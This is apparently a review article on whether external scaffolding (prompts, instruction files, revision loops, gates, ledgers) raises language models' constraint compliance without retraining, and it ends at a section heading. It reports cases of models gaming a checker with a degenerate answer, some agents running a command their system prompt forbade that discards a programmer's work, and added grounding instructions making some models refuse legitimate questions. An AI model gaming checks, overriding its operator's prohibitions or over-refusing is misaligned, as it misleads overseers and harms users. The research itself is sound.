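# Whether external scaffolding makes language models follow constraints better without retraining

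## What counts as a constraint, as compliance and as scaffolding

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People who use one usually attach conditions to their requests, such as a length, a format, a phrase to avoid, or an action that needs approval first. Models often break these conditions, especially when many apply at once or a conversation runs long. One remedy is further training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Another is to leave the weights alone and change the scaffold, which is everything around the model, such as the prompt, a checker that reads its output, or a rule in the software that carries out its actions. A company that rents a model from its developer often cannot retrain it, so the scaffold may be the only part it controls.

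A constraint is a requirement on a model's output or on its actions. Suppose an online shop has a model answer its customers and gives it four constraints: keep each reply to 40 words or fewer, never use the word "unfortunately", sound warm, and offer store credit before paying any refund. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The model pays the refund and replies, "Hi Dana, I'm so sorry the kettle arrived cracked, and thank you for the photo. I've refunded the full $35 to your card, and you should see it by Friday." The reply has 30 words, avoids the banned word and sounds warm, but the model didn't offer store credit before paying the refund, so it met three of its four constraints.

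### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is one that a program can check exactly. A few lines of code can count the words in the reply and search it for "unfortunately". Code can also check the refund rule, provided the shop's software logs every offer and payment. Warmth is a soft constraint, because someone or something has to judge it. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates constraints that simple rules can verify from those that require understanding meaning. The classification prompt in *IFDECORATOR* (2025) lists "exactly 100 words" and three bullet points as hard, and emotional tone as soft.

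Program-checked testing became popular with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 types of hard constraint. Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google published it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). By 2025 many models, including some very small ones, scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types of constraint.

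Even hard constraints can be scored wrongly. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may put that sentence in bold, which adds asterisks to the raw text, and a literal search then fails a reply that a reader would accept. Zhou and colleagues therefore also computed a lenient score, which passes a reply if any of eight versions of it passes, some with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed. This can wrongly pass an overlong reply, since cutting a line can bring it under its limit. Scoring rules about actions has a similar problem. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of customer-support agents scored from their tool calls, the requests a model sends to outside software. Models sometimes described an offer to the customer without calling the tool that records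 it, so the offer was missing from the log.

Whatever decides whether an output meets a constraint is a verifier. For hard constraints it can be a program. For soft ones it is usually an LLM judge, a second language model (or the same one again) that reads the output and gives a verdict. Peng and colleagues compared the two on a task where the verifier had to pick which of two replies followed an instruction better. Where the worse reply broke only hard constraints, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and an LLM judge 31.5%. Where it broke only soft ones, code managed 13.2% and the judge 48.1%. (A coin would score 50%. The lower figures presumably arise because a verifier that finds no difference between the replies gets no credit.)

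LLM judges are weakest at their most important task, spotting failures. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 653 constraints across 141 replies, each marked as met, partly met or broken. One instruction asked for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the reply was "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It met two of the three constraints but used the letter "e". The seven judges tested agreed with the human labels on 77% to 86% of constraints. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 85%, because 555 of the human labels were "met". *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits its test cases by difficulty. On a measure where guessing earns 50%, GPT-4o, a common judge in this field, scored 84% on the easy cases and 56% on the hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% on the hard ones. The reference answers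 came from panels of models, and human checkers agreed with a sample of them 85% of the time, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

An answer can also comply in this sense without being useful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit from the program. Judges rated that answer 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

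### Two pass rates

The kettle reply met 75% of its constraints, and it also failed. Both descriptions are correct, and they correspond to two ways of scoring a model over many requests. Take *m* requests with *k* constraints each, and let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if reply *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the replies meet:

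$$\text{per-constraint pass rate} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

The strict pass rate is the share of replies that meet all their constraints at once. Multiplying the scores within a reply does the work, since a single 0 turns the whole product into 0:

$$\text{strict pass rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) uses these formulas. The names vary a good deal between benchmarks, and two other widely used benchmarks, *FollowBench* (2023) and *CFBench* (2024), each have their own.

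| Source | Per-constraint pass rate | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (IFEval) | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| *FollowBench* | soft satisfaction rate | hard satisfaction rate |
| *CFBench* | constraint satisfaction rate | instruction satisfaction rate |
| Vasileva | marginal CSR | strict CSR |

The "hard" and "soft" rates in FollowBench are unrelated to hard and soft constraints. IFEval reports a "strict" version of both rates, where "strict" means only that the checker made no allowance for formatting. IFEval also pools all the constraints, while CFBench calculates the rate within each request and then averages over requests, so their results can differ when requests have unequal numbers of constraints. If a model meets the only constraint of one request and two of the four in another, pooling gives 60% and averaging gives 75%.

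The per-constraint rate and the strict rate diverge quickly as the number of constraints grows. If a model meets each of five constraints 90% of the time, and failures are independent, it meets all five 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% of the time. At 95% each, it meets all five 77% of the time. A scaffold that raises the per-constraint rate from 90% to 95% therefore raises the strict rate by 18 points, and researchers can report either figure. To meet all five 90% of the time, a model would need to meet each one about 98% of the time.

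The product rule assumes that failures on different constraints are independent. With five constraints at 90% each, the strict rate could be as high as 90% if all the failures fall in the same replies, or as low as 50% if no reply fails more than one constraint. Vasileva tested 15 models and found that failures on different constraints were only weakly correlated, with an average coefficient of 0.067, where 0 means no relation. The exceptions were mostly constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. The product rule is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a single model, but it fits results pooled across models less well. If one model meets every constraint and another meets each of five 80% of the time, their average per-constraint rate is 90%, but their average strict rate is 66%, not the 59% that the product rule gives.

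### Four kinds of scaffold

A scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour without changing its weights. Many sources from 2026 call it a "harness". According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the term "harness engineering" entered circulation in February of that year, along with the slogan that an agent (a model that takes actions through software) is a model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that the word still has no settled definition. Some writers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs and "harness" for the software that runs it. Gertler and colleagues drop this distinction because running systems keep rebuilding the scaffold. In older usage, a harness is a suite of tests, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. A bare model has no scaffold and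 gets only the task and its constraints.

Scaffolds for constraint-following can usefully be sorted by where they act. Some change the prompt. For example, the shop could move the refund rule to the top of its instructions, reword it, or ask the model to write a plan before it answers. The model can still break the rule after these changes, which leave its weights the same.

Other scaffolds check the model's output after it is written. In a revision loop, a verifier checks the draft, and the model is told what failed and asked for a new version. Best-of-N is simpler. The model produces N outputs, and the scaffold keeps one that passes. If each output meets all its constraints with probability *p*, and the outputs are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. With *p* at 59%, five outputs would include a passing one 99% of the time. Real outputs from one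 model are seldom that independent, because a model that fails a constraint once is likely to fail it again. Best-of-N also needs a verifier that can identify a passing output, which is easy for a word limit and harder for warmth.

A third kind blocks violations of a rule. For text, the method is constrained decoding. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software blocks every token that would break a formal rule, such as the grammar of a data format. For actions, the usual device is a gate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a function, containing no language model, that takes the name of the tool the model wants to call, the details of the call and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". In the shop, when the model tries to pay Dana, a gate would find no logged offer of credit and block the payment. The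 model gets the reason for the rejection and can try something else. A violation can still get through if the gate fails, and the gates in that study allow the call if their own code crashes.

The last kind of scaffolding is a ledger, a list of the constraints in force that is stored outside the model and inserted into each new request, so that a rule from the second message is still in the prompt at the fortieth. It is meant to produce persistence, meaning that the model still obeys a constraint in later turns. The ledger also has to drop any rule the user withdraws, or it will cause relapse, in which the model keeps obeying the withdrawn rule.

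Real systems combine these. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a customer who wants an order refunded to a Mastercard. The system has already stored the order's payment history in an external record. When the model proposes the refund, a gate checks it against that record, which shows that the customer paid by gift card, and sends it back for revision. The model explains the rule, the customer accepts, and the corrected refund goes through. This record holds facts about the order, whereas a ledger of constraints would also hold the rules.

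Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, sorts the same devices by when they operate. Guides are applied before the model acts and make a good first attempt more likely. Sensors check what the model has done and help it correct itself. She argues that a system with only sensors keeps repeating its mistakes, while one with only guides gets no feedback on whether its rules worked. Both guides and sensors can be computational, which makes them fast and consistent, or inferential, which means they rely on a language model and are slower and less predictable. Prompts and ledgers are guides, and the verifier in a revision loop is a sensor. A gate is harder to classify because it responds to an action the model has proposed but runs before that action is carried out.

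Timing does not show whether the model or an outside control makes the final decision. Gertler and colleagues distinguish guidance that the model can read from rules that hold outside its discretion, and even a complete ledger is only guidance. A system can be good at delivering a rule but bad at getting the model to follow it. The customer-support tests in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* check separately whether the agent can retrieve the refund policy, whether it then follows the policy, and whether an outside guard stops a premature refund if it does not.

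### Model, scaffold and context

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the relation between these parts into a formula:

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

*B* is the behaviour of the system in use, *M* the model's weights, *S* the scaffold and *C* the context (the users, the kind of task and the human oversight). In their example, two clinics use the same model. One passes each question straight to it. The other has a scaffold that makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. When asked about a drug interaction, the first system answers immediately, while the second waits until it has the missing facts. Since *M* is identical and *B* differs, no test of *M* alone can distinguish the two systems. Such a test can identify *B* only if *S* and *C*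 are fixed or make no difference.

The formula is more a notation than a theory, because nobody has written down the form of *f*, but it is still useful for reading results. A bare model's score is a value of *f* with almost no scaffold in *S*, and a product's score is a value of *f* with a lot of it. The gain from a scaffold is the difference between two such values for the same model and context, and it need not carry over to another model. Suppose a revision loop lifts one model from 60% to 80% and another from 90% to 92%. The loop's effect then depends on the model, so neither gain describes the loop alone. When a scaffold helps some models more than others, the difference is called the model-scaffold interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues found a marked one when they tried four scaffolds on three models. It can also be hard to separate *M* from *S*. Gertler and colleagues point out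 that developers now train models together with particular harnesses, so some of what looks like the benefit of a good scaffold may come from the model's training with it.

### Four views and what divides them

There are four main views on how far scaffolding can raise compliance. The first is that most of the gain can come from the text the model works with, because a model follows more rules when the constraints are stated better and it is shown its mistakes. The second is that text can only make compliance more likely, and that dependable compliance requires software that makes violations impossible. The third is that the model's ability sets the limit, so scaffolds can fix a few failures, but a tidier prompt will not enable a model to handle seven constraints at once if it otherwise cannot. The fourth is that there is no general answer, since the same scaffold can help one model, do nothing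 for another and make a third worse.

These views overlap, and someone could hold the second about refunds and the third about prose style. Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether the measured gains are real, given that a model can pass a checker with "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and that many of the judges are language models. The second is whether the gains last in natural conversations, where users add, change and withdraw constraints over many turns. The third is how much the scaffold and the model each contribute, since the experiments observe only the two together.

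## The case for better prompts

The prompt is the easiest part of a scaffold to change, because anyone who can send a request to a model can reword it. Advocates of better prompts argue that many failures occur because the rules are vague, buried in a long task description, or far from where the model starts to write. If they are right, a clearer prompt should remove those failures.

### Listing and rewriting the constraints

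Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, tested this by separating the task from its constraints. They used InfoBench, a benchmark of 500 requests, each with a set of yes-or-no questions for judging the answer. One request is for an appealing title for a post about avocados, and one of its questions is whether the title suits the post. A language model turned every question into an instruction, such as "Ensure the generated text is a post title". The new prompt was the original request followed by a list of these instructions.

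The list alone raised the average compliance score from 81.9% on the original requests to 91.6% for Mixtral 8x7B, and from 82.6% to 91.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are fairly small open models.

Purpura and colleagues then built a workflow that rewrites the list. It uses a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, as judge, planner and editor, and it repeats these steps:

1. The model under test writes three answers to the prompt.
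2. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 on each constraint. The workflow rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them.
3. A template turns the scores into sentences about which constraints did better or worse than in the last round.
4. The planner reads these sentences, along with the earlier answers and edits, and proposes three alternative edits. It can rephrase a constraint, split one into several, merge several into one, or change their order.
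5. The editor carries out the edits, and the new lists go back to the first step.

The workflow stops when the answers get a perfect score, when two rounds bring no improvement, or after five rounds. It keeps the list with the highest score, or the original list if no edit beat it. For example, the list for one hotel review request included a constraint requiring exactly ten reviews from ten different customers. The workflow split this into one constraint on the number of reviews and another on the customers, split two others in the same way, and the score rose by 0.125 points on the scale from 0 to 1.

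Averaged over all requests, rewriting added 0.054 to Mixtral's score and 0.046 to Llama's, about half of what the plain list had added. Around half the requests already had a perfect score with the plain list. Among the rest, rewriting raised the score for 80% of Mixtral's requests and 73% of Llama's.

There are two reasons to discount these gains. First, the judge scores each answer with the same questions that produced the list, so a model given the list has the grading criteria. The practical lesson is that a company that knows its acceptance criteria can give them to the model too. Someone who has to guess how readers will judge the answer should expect a gain of less than ten points. Second, the judge agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 96% of the time.

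Some of the gain from rewriting may also be luck. The model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a workflow that keeps the best-scoring list will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance. When the planner proposed one edit per round instead of three, the share of Mixtral's requests that improved fell from 41% to 26%. When the planner no longer saw the scores, the share fell only to 38%. The number of attempts therefore mattered more than the feedback, as one would expect if luck played a part. Rerunning the unedited lists equally often would show how much of the gain is luck.

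Rewriting can also change what a rule means. One request was that the response "should use odd-numbered sentences", which is ambiguous. The workflow rewrote this to mean sentences numbered 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the score rose by 0.37 after this and one other edit. The judge accepted that reading, but the person who wrote the request may have wanted an odd number of sentences.

### Returning the model to its assigned scope

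A much smaller change is to add a sentence or two after the user's message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OffTopicEval* on constraints about scope. They gave models system prompts (standing instructions from the developer, placed before the user's messages) for 21 specialised assistants, such as one that only books medical appointments. Each assistant received 3,351 questions outside its scope, in two versions. The direct version was an ordinary exam question, such as how to write a mixed number as an improper fraction. For the disguised version, a language model reworded the question to look like part of the assistant's job, for instance as a request to "classify" a customer's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit.

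Disguising the questions cut Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate from 70% to 4%. Lei and colleagues suspected that a misleading question placed just before the answer weakens the model's adherence to the system prompt, so they added a correction after the question. In system-prompt grounding, they began the correction with "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" and then asked for an appropriate response. In query grounding, they asked the model to reduce the question to its shortest form and respond to that, which removes the disguise.

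The table gives the English results in percent. It also shows how often each assistant accepted questions within its scope, since an assistant that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate.

| Model | Refuses disguised questions: no addition | Query grounding | System-prompt grounding | Accepts in-scope questions: no addition | Query grounding | System-prompt grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
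| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 91 | 98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 24 | 73 | 97 | 85 | 89 | 86 |
| Phi-4 15B | 28 | 75 | 80 | 95 | 91 | 84 |
| Mistral 24B | 76 | 89 | 99 | 73 | 76 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 19 | 69 | 74 | 93 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 63 | 75 | 73 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37 | 71 | 94 | 97 | 82 | 57 |

One added instruction worked about as well on Llama and Qwen3 as a prompt change can. Llama went from refusing almost no disguised questions to refusing most of them, and it still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. With the same instruction, however, Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite began to refuse many legitimate questions. Results also depend on the language of the conversation. System-prompt grounding slightly raised Mistral's acceptance of in-scope questions in English, but cut it from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. Anyone who adds such an instruction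 therefore has to test it on the model and language they will use, with both legitimate and illegitimate requests.

Some models have little to gain. With nothing added, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of the disguised questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99%.

### Order and number

If text at the end of a prompt influences the model more, the order of constraints within a list might matter too, but the evidence conflicts. The team that developed the rewriting workflow also built MOSAIC, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts for short business texts, such as a marketing email for a savings account. Each prompt has between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven models. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models obeyed constraints near the start of the list more often, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude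 3.7 Sonnet more often obeyed those near the end. Vasileva, however, shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no link between position and compliance, with an average correlation of magnitude 0.029.

Part of the disagreement may come from how MOSAIC calculates its scores. The score for a position averages over all lists long enough to have that position, so the first position's score includes every list, while the twentieth's includes only the longest lists, on which models do worse. Suppose that order has no effect, and that a model meets 95% of constraints in lists of one, with the rate falling by one point for each added constraint, to 76% in lists of twenty. The first position then scores 85.5% and the twentieth 76%, so the model appears to follow early constraints better by 9.5 points.

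This could account for some or all of the preference for early constraints, but not for the opposite preference in Mixtral, Gemini and Claude, which the method would tend to hide. Gemini and Claude also peaked at position 19 and dropped sharply at position 20. Only about 200 prompts have a twentieth constraint, and the constraints differ greatly in difficulty (DeepSeek-R1 8B met one about dashed lists 7% of the time and several others almost always), so a slightly uneven mix at one position could produce a peak or a drop.

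Vasileva's test also has limits. Her lists stop at 12 constraints, and a correlation detects a steady rise or fall but can miss a jump at a single position. She also used newer models and only constraints that a program can check, while MOSAIC uses a language model to judge about a third of its constraints. Both results could be correct under their own conditions, but there is little reason to expect reordering to help much with lists of 12 or fewer constraints.

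The number of constraints has a clearer effect. In Vasileva's data, models met a single constraint 72% of the time on average, and each added constraint reduced the per-constraint pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. In MOSAIC, nearly all models did worse once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Deleting unneeded rules is likely to help more than reordering them or asking for a plan first, which changed nothing in Vasileva's tests. The number of requirements matters, not the number of lines. When the workflow split the constraints in the hotel-review list, the list grew longer but compliance still improved.

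A prompt writer can also look for rules that make each other harder to follow. In MOSAIC, most models were less likely to reach the required reading level when they used the required keywords, presumably because the keywords were hard words. Easier keywords would reduce the conflict. Vasileva saw almost no such interference between constraints, but her software had already removed combinations that no answer could satisfy. People writing real prompts have to check for those combinations themselves.

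### Standing instruction files

To avoid repeating constraints that apply to every task in a project, programmers who use coding agents (models that edit files and run commands) put them in a text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent adds this file's content to the prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there throughout. More than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file.

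*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence that such text works. McMillan tested a rule that no model would follow by accident, to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", in 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Without the configuration file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 68% of functions and Opus 4.6 to 55%. Opus 4.7 reached 82%, though under a newer version of Claude Code and counting only the sessions in which it wrote code.

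The layout of the file hardly mattered. Compliance stayed between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500, and between 62% and 68% wherever the rule appeared in a 250-line file, which agrees with Vasileva's result on position. Adding a second file with a contradictory rule made no detectable difference. The task mattered far more. Sonnet followed the rule in 71% of functions when it built a new dashboard and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. In the dashboard task, among the first three functions it wrote, Sonnet marked 98% of the component functions, but from the sixteenth function onwards it marked only 14%. The rule was in the prompt the whole time, so a better-organised file would probably not have prevented the decline.

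Agents also follow real instruction files only in part. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules in real files with the code agents submitted. Agents followed the rules more often than not, but the rules split sharply between those they followed consistently and those they never followed. Developers need to know which rules agents never follow, and an average compliance rate doesn't show this.

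An instruction file also competes with other text. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OctoBench*, tested eight models on 217 coding tasks with rules from several sources, including the system prompt, the user's request and the project's instruction file. Three LLM judges checked an average of 33 requirements per task. The per-constraint pass rate was between 80% and 86%, but the strict pass rate was only between 10% and 28%. (With 33 independent checks at 86% each, the strict rate would be below 1%, so the failures must have clustered in certain tasks.)

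Ding and colleagues also wrote 32 tasks in which two sources of instructions contradicted each other. Depending on the model, the system prompt was followed over the instruction file 61% to 94% of the time, and the user's request was followed over the file 67% to 96% of the time. Models did not consistently favor either the system prompt or the user's request over the other. The exact figures are rough because there were so few tasks, but all eight models favored both sources over the file. Where a rule appears within the file seems to matter less than which source contains it, so a developer who cares about a rule should put it in the system prompt as well as the file.

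Restating a rule can help too. When Ding and colleagues took the checks a model had failed and added them to the user's request as explicit constraints, the strict pass rate of four models rose by 7 to 17 points. The constraint lists in the rewriting workflow repeat much of the request, and system-prompt grounding directs the model back to text it already has. All three methods raised compliance for most of the models tested. But none repeats the original text unchanged, so the benefit could come from the repetition, the clearer wording or the later position.

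An agent can follow a context file without doing the job better. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests on 138 real programming tasks, files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. Files written by language models slightly lowered the success rate. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran two agents on up to 17 tasks each and found no measurable effect on correctness. By his simulation, an experiment this small would miss a 30-point effect 43% of the time. He also inspected the near misses and found that the agents lacked programming skill rather than information that a file could have supplied.

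These results don't count against using prompts for constraints. A rule about which tool to use, or how to mark a function, can be worth following even if it doesn't improve the success rate. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per session without the file and 2.4 times with it. The comparison covers only a few tasks, but fewer slow test runs are the kind of benefit we can expect from such a file.

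### Only a request

The main objection to relying on better prompts is that the model may not follow them. McMillan points out that nothing in an instruction file confirms that the agent followed it. In one of Ding and colleagues' conflict tests, the system prompt told the model that it was "ABSOLUTELY FORBIDDEN" from running a command that discards a programmer's work, and the user then asked for that command. Six of the eight models always refused. Doubao-Seed-1.8 ran the command in 75% of cases and ChatGLM-4.6 in all of them, sometimes after precautions such as checking the state of the project. Clearer wording would probably not have prevented this.

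Defenders of prompting have a good argument when a constraint is soft, such as a warm tone. No program can force a shop's reply about a broken kettle to sound warm, so the shop has to ask for warmth in the prompt, even if it later adds a judge to check. They can also point out that software which blocks a forbidden action doesn't give the model an alternative. A model that has read the refund rule can offer store credit straight away, while one that hasn't will propose the refund and be blocked. In McMillan's experiment, all compliance depended on the model having read the rule.

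Defenders of better prompts largely concede that prompts are not enough for actions that are costly or hard to undo. Lei and colleagues call their added sentences initial steps and see the underlying problem as one of alignment, and Voria and colleagues suggest that some agents may need enforcement beyond the file. Even the best result in the table, Mistral with system-prompt grounding, still answered about 7 in every 1,000 disguised questions. A shop could tolerate that rate if the result were occasional help with arithmetic homework, but probably not if it were an unauthorised refund.

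## The case for checking and revising the output

Prompting a model to follow constraints doesn't guarantee that it will, so the next step is to check the output and have the model try again if it broke any. Advocates of revision loops argue that repairing a flawed answer is easier than writing a perfect one, because a draft that breaks one rule out of ten already meets the other nine.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) compared revising an answer with writing new ones. Llama 3.3 70B either wrote five fresh answers to a request or rewrote its first answer five times, and in each case a judge picked the best of the five. The rewrites met more constraints, though the fresh answers took slightly less compute.

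### DeCRIM and the quality of the critic

An early loop built for requests with many constraints was DeCRIM, short for "decompose, critique and refine". Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, describe four steps:

1. The model answers the request.
2. A decomposer, which can be the same model, splits the request into a list of constraints.
3. A critic checks the answer against the list. If it finds no violation, the loop ends. Otherwise it writes down which constraints the answer broke.
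4. The model rewrites the answer with the request, its previous answer and the criticism in its prompt, and the loop returns to step 3, for up to ten rounds.

The paper tests the method on Mistral 7B, a small open model, using IFEval and RealInstruct, a set of 302 requests that real users had sent to AI assistants. One user asked for a Twitter post that made fun of humanity and had no hashtags, and all four models tested on that request, including GPT-4, added hashtags. The table gives strict pass rates in percent. The first row already includes a reminder to follow all the constraints.

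| Set-up | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no loop | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Mistral lists the constraints and criticises itself | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Mistral lists the constraints, trained critic | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| Correct list, Mistral criticises itself | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Correct list, trained critic | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Correct list, near-perfect critic | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4, no loop | 78.8 | 79.3 |

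The trained critic was a second copy of Mistral, fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, while the copy that wrote the answers was not retrained. With the correct list, the loop with this critic gained 5.6 points on RealInstruct and 4.8 on IFEval, which the paper's abstract reports as relative improvements of 7.3% and 8.0%. Each loop's score comes from the number of rounds that worked best, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

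The same Mistral model wrote every answer in the first six rows. It gained almost nothing from critiquing its own answers but overtook GPT-4 on both benchmarks when given a near-perfect critic, so it could repair its mistakes once something else found them. A separate test of the critics supports this. Mistral scored 22 out of 100 for finding broken constraints, compared with 40 for the trained critic and 66 for GPT-4-Turbo.

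Ferraz and colleagues call the near-perfect critic an unrealistic upper bound. That critic was GPT-4-Turbo on RealInstruct and the benchmark's own checking program on IFEval. Each also graded the answers, which inflates the top scores. For hard constraints such as word limits, though, the bound is more realistic than it sounds, because a company that sets a limit can write a program to check it.

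### A word limit checked by code

*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checked and revised its output in a shared task on answering patients' questions from their medical records. Answers were limited to 75 words and had to cite the supporting sentences in the clinical note. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 wrote the answers, and software checked each one's length, citations and format. If the software found a violation, it called the model again with the previous answer and the specific error, for up to five corrections.

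| Share of answers that pass (%) | First answer | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 85.9 | 90.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Test data | 64.3 | 72.8 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 98.1 | 100 |

The test notes were longer than the development notes, and first answers did much worse on them, but a loop with an exact checker brought all 1,171 answers across both sets within the limit. The sample is narrower than it looks, since those answers come from repeated runs on 20 development cases and 47 test cases.

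The first correction repaired only about a quarter of the failed test answers, even though it specified the error, so most needed further correction. Length caused 95% of the errors on the test data, perhaps partly because the prompt set a range of 70 to 75 words, which left almost no room for miscounting. A lower target would probably have avoided many corrections, but the answers would have been shorter than the clinicians' own, which averaged 73.5 words.

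The loop also didn't correct anything it didn't check. On the development cases, the answers matched the clinicians' in word and sentence count, but they read at a US grade level of 13.9, compared with 10.7 for the clinicians'. Grade 13.9 is college level, and the readers are patients who may be unwell and worried. *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, the first author's account of the project, points out that every overlong answer triggered a correction, but nothing detected answers that were too hard to read. The team could have added a readability formula, which code can compute, but a formula only approximates what a patient will understand.

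### Instruction Boosting and longer lists

Elder and colleagues wanted to know how well revision works as the number of constraints grows. They built SCALEDIF from 538 of the IFEval requests by removing the original constraints and giving each request ten new ones from a pool of 26 types. Their software rejected contradictory combinations, such as requiring and forbidding the same word. They then deleted constraints at random to make versions with eight, six, four and two constraints.

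Their method, Instruction Boosting, takes a finished answer and revises it in one of several ways:

- Detect+Repair has a judge identify the broken constraints and the model rewrite the answer once to fix them.
- Best-of-N has the model rewrite the answer five times, and the judge picks the rewrite that seems to meet the most constraints.
- Map Reduce has the model fix each broken constraint in a separate rewrite and then merge the rewrites into one answer.

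They also ran Best-of-N with exact checking programs instead of the judge, to measure the quality of the rewrites separately from the judge's mistakes.

With ten constraints, Best-of-N raised Llama 3.3 70B's per-constraint pass rate from 66% to 70%, using a judge that was right about 73% of the time. With exact checking instead, the pass rate reached 75%, a gain of 8.5 points, so using the judge achieved about half the gain available from the rewrites. Detect+Repair used the least computation but gained less than Best-of-N, and Map Reduce needed far more computation than Detect+Repair for a small improvement.

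Elder and colleagues summarise their results as gains of up to 7 points with two constraints and up to 4 with ten. These figures come from different models, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 70B respectively, so they don't show that revision becomes less effective as constraints are added. The best gain among the five models shrank, but Llama's own gain grew, as one would expect, because it already met 88% of the constraints in lists of two and had little to repair.

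One explanation for this is that longer lists contain more "soft conflicts", pairs of constraints that a model can meet together but only with difficulty. To measure them, Elder and colleagues had Llama answer each request with only two of its constraints at a time, and counted how often at least one of the two failed. If *c*<sub>ij</sub> is that count for constraints *i* and *j*, the conflict score of a request with *k* constraints is

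$$\text{conflict score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}$$

The average score rose from 0.24 with two constraints to 2.03 with ten, and requests with higher scores had lower pass rates after boosting.

The rise is weaker evidence than it appears. The sum has *k*(*k* − 1) terms and the formula divides by *k*, so the score grows in proportion to *k* − 1 even if no pair becomes harder. Dividing the score by *k* − 1 gives between 0.22 and 0.24 at every length. If these figures are shares of responses, they are about what we would expect without any conflict, since a model that meets each constraint 88% of the time, independently, fails at least one of two 23% of the time. The averages fit Vasileva's finding that constraints rarely interfere with one another, though some pairs surely do conflict.

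The judge's errors are a better-supported explanation. With ten constraints, the judge has to get five times as many verdicts right as with two, and a rewrite that fixes one constraint can break the nine others. But even exact checking left a quarter of the constraints unmet, so a better judge would not have been enough.

### How reliable the verifier has to be

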